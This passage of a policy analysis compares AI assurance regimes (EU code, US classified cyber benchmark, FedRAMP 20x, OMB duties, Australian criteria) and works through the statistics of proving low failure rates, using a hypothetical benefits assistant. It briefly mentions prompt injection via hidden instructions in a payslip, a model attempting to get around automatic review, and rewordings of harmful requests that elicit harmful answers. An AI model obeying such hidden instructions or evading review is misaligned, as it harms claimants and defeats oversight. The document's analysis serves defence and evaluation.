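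The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Digital Omnibus notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can cite the code as evidence, but the Commission does not have to assume that following it is enough. Still, a regulator backs the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

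The code gives the benefits agency useful background on the company that supplies the model. It does not cover misdirected letters, which are much too small to be a systemic risk.

### The classified US test

The American approach starts from a much narrower concern. The White House order of 2 June 2026 deals with models that are good at breaking into computers. It required the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to set up a procedure within 60 days.

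The departments had to build a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets this threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners might be power companies or banks, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar one.

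The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still fit the description. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming.

The benchmark measures how dangerous a model could be in an attacker's hands, and a high score brings the model into the scheme. A score below the threshold shows only that the model has limited hacking ability, but an agency could easily misread it as evidence that the model is secure. The model may still follow any instruction hidden in a payslip, and the NSA would have no reason to check for this. Skill at designing biological viruses also does not make a model "covered".

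The order does not mention the government's own AI testing centre, which was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has been called CAISSI since that autumn. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The centre cannot demand a model or stop a release. The director of NIST, its parent body, is one of the officials the three departments consult under the June order. The NSA, which publishes far less about its work, makes the decision about the threshold.

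### The framework that the public cannot read

The order also called for a voluntary framework, the rules under which developers submit their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at the White House on 4 August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini reported that Microsoft was among the companies that reviewed it. The public does not know which models the framework covers or what its thresholds are. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

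The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it published the test questions, they would end up in the training data of the next models, and a high score might then reflect only memorization. Publishing a realistic hacking test could also reveal weaknesses that real systems still have. If the threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and other governments would learn what the NSA finds difficult.

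These reasons for secrecy apply to the questions and perhaps to the passing score. They do not obviously apply to the rest of the framework, such as who may take part, how long a review lasts, what the government may do with a model and how a company can object to a decision. The order also makes this distinction, describing the benchmarking process as classified but not the framework.

Smaller AI developers are unhappy about the secrecy, Fortune reported. A company that was not at the White House cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, so, unlike its larger competitors, it cannot plan for a month's delay or warn its investors. Small companies that only buy AI may lose out too if the government and the largest developers decide between them who counts as a trusted partner and gets the best models first.

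### Whether the result is a licence

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

The government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, an action the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that by then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

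The legal basis was doubtful, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's Executive Power Blog calls the export rules "a strained fit". US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if it happens inside the United States. But the essay points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the bureau in charge of export controls has said "potential access" is not a release. The bureau might instead have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau had rescinded in May 2025.

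In October 2026, the law and national security publication Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the result is a licensing system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which is closer to the right, predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

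The argument is that a sensible company would show the government its model before selling it, so nearly every developer will volunteer. If a developer does not, officials may make it withdraw the model after customers have started to depend on it. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and a bank or a benefits agency that had built a service on one of them would have had to find a replacement at once.

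No company needs a permit, officials have forced a withdrawal only once, and the models came back within three weeks. A court might well find that no licensing requirement exists in law. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as a continuation of the administration's usual way of governing, through broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rule-making. On this view, there is less of a "system" than Lawfare's title suggests. Still, Lawfare seems right about the effect on developers, who have to act on what the government might do.

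For a buyer, though, this is a poor substitute for a licence. Medicine regulators publish their criteria, decide on each application and give reasons that the company can challenge in court. A hospital can look up what a medicine is approved for. The agency buying the benefits assistant gets none of this. It cannot even assume that a model on the market has government approval, because models below the secret threshold never go through the process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Both the article and Anthropic object to the lack of rules, though the article notes that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models.

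NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It argues that a mandatory system would need a government test for detecting when a model has become dangerous, and the order has the government build one. Congress could build on that test if it ever decided to require approval. This seems fair for cyberattacks, but nobody has ordered an equivalent test for the mistakes a benefits assistant makes.

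### What the companies promised in September

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on the six companies that signed it to carry it out. Its four layers of control, which run from the company's own controls up to a board committee, closely resemble the four roles in Commitment 8 of the EU code, and both borrow from how banks organise risk management. The European Commission can ask to see how a company has assigned those roles and can fine it for breaking the underlying law, but nobody has these powers under the accord. Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, signed the accord.

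A week later, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, criticised the pact in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), objecting that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Suppose one of the assistant's developer's controls is "we monitor for harmful disclosures". The internal team confirms that monitoring takes place, the auditor confirms that the team has checked, and the board committee receives the auditor's report. All four layers have worked as promised, yet the developer may be monitoring only one conversation in a million. Adding layers does not help if each one checks against a requirement that the company wrote for itself.

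The accord has some advantages. The companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and they can change a control in a week, while Congress has gone years without passing a general AI law. A public promise also gives journalists, employees and investors grounds to criticize a company that breaks it. It may have some indirect legal force too, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when a company broke its own published privacy policy. However, it is harder to prove that a company has broken a vague promise.

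The companies' agreement to meet regularly and set common standards is the more interesting part of the accord, because a self-regulatory body could grow out of it. American nuclear power companies created one in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member and grades the results. The grades are confidential, but they affect what a plant pays for insurance, and the chief executives see how their plants compare. Every owner has a reason to care about the worst plant, since another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

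AI companies share that interest to some extent. But the nuclear institute works alongside a federal regulator that can shut down a plant, so members who ignore their colleagues risk regulatory action. Power companies in different regions also rarely compete for customers, whereas AI companies compete for nearly all of theirs and must ensure that a safety agreement does not break antitrust law. A body made up of the accord's six signatories would leave out many developers, including Chinese ones such as Z.ai, whose models American companies can also use.

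### Three years of drafting and a doubling every 3.6 months

All these texts describe a technology that changes while people are writing them. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI "time horizons" now double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly about software.

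If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, growing 1,024-fold. A committee that began three years of drafting when models could do one-hour tasks would publish when they could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. A trend extrapolated that far is not very reliable, but even if the doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would still grow 32-fold during the drafting.

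The delay in Europe was long enough for a sensible requirement to become impractical. In March 2025, just before CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, the time horizon of the best models was about an hour. By November 2026, a month after the first harmonised standard took effect, it had reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. A drafter in early 2025 could sensibly have required a clerk to read everything the benefits assistant wrote, since it wrote one letter at a time. An assistant that works through several days' worth of records, searches and emails by itself gives the clerk too much to read, so the same requirement becomes either very expensive or a formality.

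Some requirements stay useful much longer than others. Experts did much of the work on ISO/IEC 42001 before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies can still use the standard because a duty to name a responsible person or investigate complaints does not depend on what a model can do. A standard that lists the jailbreaks a model must resist could be out of date before the vote to approve it. But an agency learns the least about its AI assistant from the requirements that last longest.

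Standards bodies could separate the requirement from the attacks used to test it. A standard that changes slowly could require an AI assistant to resist the current set of attacks, and a government testing centre could revise that set every few months without another vote by national bodies. The "state of the art" clause in the EU code works in a similar way, except that nobody publishes the current set. Separating them would let the tests keep up with the models, but whoever revised the tests would decide how strict the standard was, and could weaken it as quickly as strengthen it.

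## Approving an AI system for government use

Federal agencies are already using AI systems while standards bodies are still developing standards for them. Before any federal information system handles real data, a senior official must accept the risk of running it by signing an authorisation to operate. If the benefits agency is federal, its assistant must go through the same five steps as a payroll database and then meet further requirements that apply only to AI.

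### Five steps to a signature

The agency first rates the system as low, moderate or high impact on the government's scale. It separately grades the harm that would follow if outsiders read the information, if someone changed it without permission, and if it became unavailable. The highest of the three grades becomes the system's overall rating. For example, an assistant that handles medical notes and payment records would rate moderate on the first two, because a leaked note or a tampered payment record would do serious harm. It would rate low on the third, because clerks could take over for a day. Its overall rating would be moderate.

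A database that only stored the same records would get the same grade. The assistant's ability to send email does not raise the grade. Neither does the chance that the model misreads pension details, because under this method a change to information counts as a breach only if it is unauthorised, and the assistant has permission to write in the file.

The grade determines which security controls the agency starts from. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists 149 for a low system, 287 for a moderate one and 370 for a high one, and the agency adjusts the list to suit the system. One control limits each account to the records it needs. If the agency applies it strictly, the assistant can open only the file of the citizen whose case it is handling. Another control requires input checks, which for a payslip usually means confirming that the file is a PDF and contains no virus. A payslip with hidden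 instructions would pass these checks, because the instructions are ordinary text. Penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, is on the list for high systems but not for moderate ones.

NIST published the current edition of the catalogue in 2020, before agencies had anything like the assistant, and is now writing "overlays" that adapt the controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for language-model assistants and one for single AI agents. By late October 2026, the project had produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifies cases, so the benefits agency has no overlay to use yet. The finished overlays will still focus on keeping information secret, unaltered and available, so they may do little about misread pensions.

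Next, an assessor who did not build the system reads documents, interviews staff and runs tests to check whether the controls work. The assessor might log in as the assistant, try to open a stranger's file and confirm that the system refuses. This is good evidence that that particular control works. But no control requires that fewer than one record in 100,000 go to the wrong citizen, so the assessor has no reason to test the model on thousands of letters.

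The authorising official then reads the security plan, the assessor's report and the list of unfixed weaknesses. The official can refuse, sign, or sign with conditions, such as a limit of 1,000 cases a day until the vendor repairs the logs. The official can sign even if some controls failed, and two officials could both follow the rules yet make opposite decisions about the same weaknesses. The procedure makes a named person who has seen the evidence answerable for the decision.

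Once the assistant is running, the agency has to keep monitoring it by scanning for known software flaws, reviewing logs and retesting controls. In June 2026, the government's cybersecurity agency issued a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off minor ones (CISA, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, AI was part of the reason, because it increases the number of flaws found and shortens the time available to fix them. But the directive is about patching, not about agencies' own AI. If the assistant began to misread one pension letter in fifty, a scanner for software flaws would not detect it.

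### FedRAMP and its 20x redesign

The assistant's model runs on the vendor's computers, and it would be impractical for every agency that buys the service to inspect them separately. The government created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that agencies could share one security review of a cloud service. Each agency still authorises its own use of the service.

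On FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, vendors describe in writing how they meet each control, and some descriptions go out of date soon after the assessor reads them. The newer route, 20x, relies more on automated checks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and that vendors must now report some security incidents within 15 minutes.

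FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the 46 statements about security that are central to 20x. One is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. A vendor could test this by having a program try to open a forbidden file every hour. The test would reveal a mistaken permission the same day, whereas a yearly assessment might take months to find it.

How much a vendor has to automate depends on the certification class. The table combines the rules from FedRAMP (2026) with the state of the market in early November 2026, as reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

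| Class | Closest older level | Automated checks per indicator | Past results the vendor must supply | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Optional | Optional | Seven |
| B | Low | At least one, recommended | Recommended | 12 from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | At least two | Six months | Perplexity, plus ChatGPT and about a dozen others from the pilot |
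| D | High | At least four | 18 months | None |

Class A is the lowest grade, although it sounds like the top one. A vendor can get it with a commercial security audit from the past year and evidence on seven of the 46 indicators. An assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor is optional. A buyer who sees only the words "FedRAMP certified" could easily overestimate the service. The benefits assistant is a moderate system, so it would normally need Class C.

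None of the 46 indicators concerns what a model writes. If the vendor replaced the assistant's model with one that invented pension rules, the service could still meet all of them. The closest indicator requires automated testing of changes to the service, but the vendor chooses the tests. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), a draft that the programme removed from its website in January 2025, stated that FedRAMP considers how well a service protects data and "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality".

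The fast track for AI has the same limit. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chatbots for federal workers. To qualify, a chatbot needed business features such as single sign-on and had to keep customers' data separate. It also needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. There was no accuracy requirement. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through the same authorised service a year later. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks before.

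Agencies may also find it hard to require stricter security. A preview of the 2026 rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), barred agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate found a "demonstrable need". This spares vendors from answering a slightly different questionnaire for each agency. But the benefits agency might need such a finding before it could make the vendor accept six weeks of test attacks on the model. Testing how accurately the assistant reads pension letters should be easier to justify, because accuracy is not a security requirement.

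### Extra duties for high-impact AI

The federal rules on a model's behaviour come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The main one is still memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It requires someone to accept the risk of the particular use of AI, separately from the authorisation to operate, so the assistant needs two acceptances of risk.

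The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that AI used to decide who gets critical federal benefits is high-impact. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

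Whether the assistant counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". The agency could argue that its clerks make the decisions and the assistant only recommends. But if each clerk has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each case, and most will probably accept what the assistant wrote. The memorandum warns that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, but it lets the agency decide whether a system qualifies. The government's personnel office has already read the category narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports the office's view that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, although OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

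For high-impact AI, the agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. It tests the system before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and rights. A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on it, and an official signs.
3. It monitors the system for harmful effects and for changes in how well it works.
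4. It trains the staff who use the output.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It collects feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had a year to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. The sixth practice, offering appeals, is the most useful one for a household whose payments have stopped by mistake, a harm that no FedRAMP indicator covers. It helps much less when someone's medical notes have gone to a stranger, because an appeal cannot undo the disclosure.

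The memorandum does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of tests. An agency without access to the model itself may send questions to the service and check the answers, or give the vendor test data and accept the results. Suppose the benefits agency tests the assistant on 200 letters and finds no misdirected records. If the true rate were one in 1,000 cases, the assistant would send 100 records a day to strangers, but a test of 200 letters would still find no errors about 82 percent of the time.

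The chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The Biden administration's rules allowed waivers too, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out, but agencies now have to disclose them publicly.

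Pilot programmes are exempt if they have "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer approves them, although they should still follow the practices where they can. The memorandum does not define "limited". A pilot that took 1 percent of the assistant's cases would handle 1,000 a day, or about 180,000 in six months. The agency should let those citizens opt out, but only "when possible".

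### What agencies ask of vendors

An agency can most easily demand evidence from a vendor before it signs the contract. M-25-22, the purchasing memorandum that accompanies M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's version in April 2025 and tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI quickly and at a reasonable cost, according to MeriTalk. M-25-21 recommends that agencies test what they buy in real-world conditions and check that a vendor has not trained its model on the test questions. Because these are only recommendations, an agency that is short of time can skip them.

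Since December 2025, agencies buying language models have also had to follow M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which carries out a presidential order that calls for models to be truthful and politically neutral. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must provide documents on how they trained the model and reduced its risks, along with its scores on tests of accuracy and bias. These requirements do not apply to models that an agency gets under a free open-source licence, although OMB wants agencies to examine those too. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

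The benefits agency can learn something about the model from a benchmark score, but not how often the assistant will confuse two claimants called Maria Lopez. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, drafted its own AI contract clause in March 2026. The draft would bar vendors from using government data to train their models and require them to allow any lawful government use, but it would not limit errors.

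The government may eventually do more of the testing itself. NIST lists an agreement for its AI testing centre to help GSA evaluate models at the purchasing stage for USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. Agencies would then not each have to repeat the same basic tests, but each would still have to test the whole assistant with its own letters, records and email tool.

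### Australia's more detailed standard

Australia tells its agencies more precisely how to deal with harm. The government's technical standard for AI lists numbered criteria that agencies either "must" or "should" meet. The table shows the criteria on harm, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 11*, and on testing for safety and reliability, from its *Statement 28*, next to the closest duty in OMB's minimum practices.

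| Criterion | What the Australian agency does | Closest US practice |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (must) | Analyses possible harms, using functional safety standards | An impact assessment, with no set method for finding harms |
| 39 (must) | Builds in ways to prevent, detect and stop harm, such as filters, fault logs and a manual override | Human oversight, and a fail-safe where practicable |
| 40 (should) | Lets staff adjust critical settings when they install the system | None |
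| 101 (must) | Tests speed and use of resources under load | None |
| 102 (must) | Feeds the system wrong or harmful inputs and causes faults on purpose | Testing before use, with the content left to the agency |
| 103 (must) | Tests reliability over a long period, with unusual cases and extreme conditions | Testing that reflects expected real-world results |
| 104 (should) | Hires or appoints people to attack the system | None |

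Functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508, require engineers to work out how each part of a system could fail. For the benefits assistant, they might find that the record lookup sometimes returns two people with the same name, and that the model then mixes their files. Criterion 39 mentions checks for the disclosure of sensitive information. A small program could compare every name in an outgoing email with the name on the claimant's file, and hold the message if any differ. This would catch many of the misdirected records that an address filter lets through.

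The Australian criteria give better engineering advice than OMB's list, but neither sets a pass mark. The Australian criteria also require testing for slow responses but only recommend testing against attackers, which is odd because a stolen file does much more damage than a slow answer about a pension.

### Defence and classified systems

OMB's memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes classified networks and systems for intelligence, weapons and military command. The legal definition of that category excludes routine business systems such as payroll, so a Pentagon chatbot that decided soldiers' pay claims would have to follow the same seven practices as the benefits assistant. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices, although OMB encourages them to comply.

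A classified system still needs an official's authorisation, but the grading works differently because the agency keeps the three grades for secrecy, alteration and outage separate when it chooses controls. An archive of satellite images could rate high for secrecy and low for outages, and get controls to match. The vendor may also have to install a copy of the model on an isolated network, which makes the model much harder for outsiders to reach but no more accurate.

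The national security memorandum of June 2026 gives the military a protection that the benefits agency lacks. Companies need prior approval to alter the AI models that the military uses, according to Chen (2026) in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. Officers can therefore be fairly sure that they are using the model that somebody tested, but a known fault stays in place until someone approves the repair. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum also directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries.

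The Pentagon has long had a stricter rule for how autonomous weapons behave than any that applies to the benefits assistant. Its directive, to which OMB's memorandum refers military users, calls for realistic tests of whether a weapon works as intended when an adversary is trying to interfere with it.

### The same model in a public app

A citizen can use a phone app to ask the same model the same questions a government employee would. No official has approved the app, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* stresses that the June 2026 order does not require approval. Any voluntary government test of the model before release would apply equally to public and government use. Most of the other checks apply only to government use.

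| Check | Benefits assistant | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the service | FedRAMP certification and the agency's own authorisation | The company decides, and may pay for a commercial audit |
| Acceptance of the risk | Named officials sign | The user agrees to the company's terms |
| Testing for the user's purpose | Compulsory for high-impact uses, without a pass mark | No federal duty |
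| Human review of a harmful answer | Usually, if it affects a decision about the citizen | No federal duty |
| Use of uploads for training | The agency should forbid it in the contract | Depends on the company's terms and the user's settings |

General consumer law still protects the app's users. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue a company that deceives its customers, and state laws require companies to tell people about many kinds of data breach. But these laws mostly apply after the harm has happened, and a wrong answer from the app does not necessarily count as deception.

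Some of the difference makes sense. The app cannot stop anyone's pension, and its users can stop using it at any time, whereas a claimant has to deal with the agency. A government could never finish approving every use of a general-purpose app, because people ask the app about everything from recipes to chemotherapy.

The public app can still do the same damage as the agency's assistant, and leave less trace. Suppose a widow asks both whether she qualifies for a survivor's pension, and both wrongly tell her no. If the agency's assistant turns down her claim, the decision is on file and she can appeal to a person. If she believes the app and never applies, she has no decision to appeal, and no agency will count the error. Claimants can also lose the government's protections without knowing it. A clerk in a hurry might paste a claimant's letter into the public app on a personal phone, and none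 of the agency's contracts, logs or signatures would cover what happened to it there.

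## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The White House budget office sets no minimum number of tests for high-impact AI, but an agency can calculate one from the failure rate it will accept and the confidence level it wants. For example, the benefits assistant's certificate required 300,000 test cases without a misdirected record to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the assistant misdirects at most one record per 100,000 cases.

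### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant misdirects a record in a fraction p of cases. It gets one case right with probability 1 − p and, if the cases are independent, n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases with no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 300,000 cases, that limit is one in 100,000.

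A single failure raises the limit. The tester then needs the value of p at which a run with no failures or one would happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7/n. The table shows what this means for different claims.

| Claimed limit | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure | Time for the clean run at 100,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
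| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 7 hours |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 3 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 30 days |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 82 years |

A report of zero failures means little without the number of trials. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives 0.0 percent as the share of samples in which the model tried to get around an automatic review. If that figure came from 2,000 samples, the true rate could still be as high as one in 670, compared with one in 670,000 for two million samples.

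Good systems can also fail the test. An assistant that misdirects one record in 200,000 has half the error rate the certificate allows, but only a 22 percent chance of completing 300,000 cases without an error. An assistant that makes one error in a million cases would still fail about one time in four. The agency can reduce this risk by planning for 474,000 cases and allowing one error. The second assistant would then pass 92 percent of the time.

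The agency has to choose the test plan before it starts. If it runs 300,000 cases, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 474,000, an assistant exactly at the limit passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a pass even more. If a vendor submits five versions, all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 23 percent.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

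The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, a single unit would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to show that it meets this limit.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units tested at once.

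Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could reach the target faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure, because the remaining bugs hardly ever cause one.

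Butler and Finelli allowed for one kind of exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. The benefits assistant partly qualifies, because testers can run many copies at once. If a case takes five minutes, 10,000 copies would finish three billion cases in a little under three years. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and at a minute per answer, that would take 25,000 clerks working for a year.

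*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its top level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier evidence can add

An agency usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how the vendor built it and how well the vendor's earlier products worked. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how much such knowledge helps.

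They began with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. After a failure-free run of length t₀, this observer should put the chance of a further failure-free run of length t at t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of repeating the first run is only one half. After 300,000 cases without a failure, the agency would have an even chance of another three failure-free days and a less than 1 percent chance of a failure-free year.

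They then gave the observer a prior belief and updated it with the test result using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. Suppose a system needs a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours, and the testers have time for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer has to put the chance at 46 percent before the test to reach 50 percent after it. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief, so someone has to justify that belief with other evidence.

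A vendor's good record justifies only limited confidence in a new product. If we again start from ignorance, and a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product falls short. This estimate also assumes that somebody has shown the old products to be as reliable as the new one has to be, and that the new product resembles them. The second assumption is weak if, for example, a company that has built payroll databases releases a language model with an email tool.

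Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets. They suggested designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, did not let a plant's designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the designers had to provide separate protection. In a 2011 article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they held to this view but denied having set a numerical limit for all software. How low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

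### Redundancy and shared faults

Designers of aircraft hardware get very low failure rates from ordinary parts by installing several units and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli applied the same idea to software. In their example, three separately written versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail on the same run. If the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together once in a trillion runs, and there are three such pairs. At one run per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 90 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as about one in 100.

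A long test would probably not show which figure is right. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers would most likely see no joint failure in a hundred years of running the system. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would rate the system about 300 times safer than it is.

Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In the best known, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so programmers working separately still make mistakes in the same places. In the review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found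 clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

Language models are likely to share more faults than these programs did. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some train on answers from a competitor's model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, the same rewording was the most likely to get a harmful answer from both Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a possible sign of a shared fault. This single example does not show how often models share faults, which an agency that relies on voting would need to know.

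Suppose the agency has three models read each pension letter and takes the majority answer, and each model misreads one letter in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 330,000 letters. If a tenth of each model's errors come from letters that all three misread in the same way, the majority will be wrong about once in 10,000, and adding a fourth or fifth model with the same weakness would hardly help.

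Adding a check that works differently from the model is usually a better use of effort. Suppose the assistant addresses one letter in 10,000 to the wrong person, and a small program that compares names catches 999 out of 1,000 of these errors when the names differ. If the names always differed, the combined failure rate would be one in ten million. But the program cannot distinguish two claimants called Maria Lopez, and the assistant is especially likely to confuse them too. If one misdirected letter in 50 involves people with the same name, the combined rate is about one in 480,000. Comparing claim numbers as well would remove most of that weakness.

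### How AI tests break the assumptions

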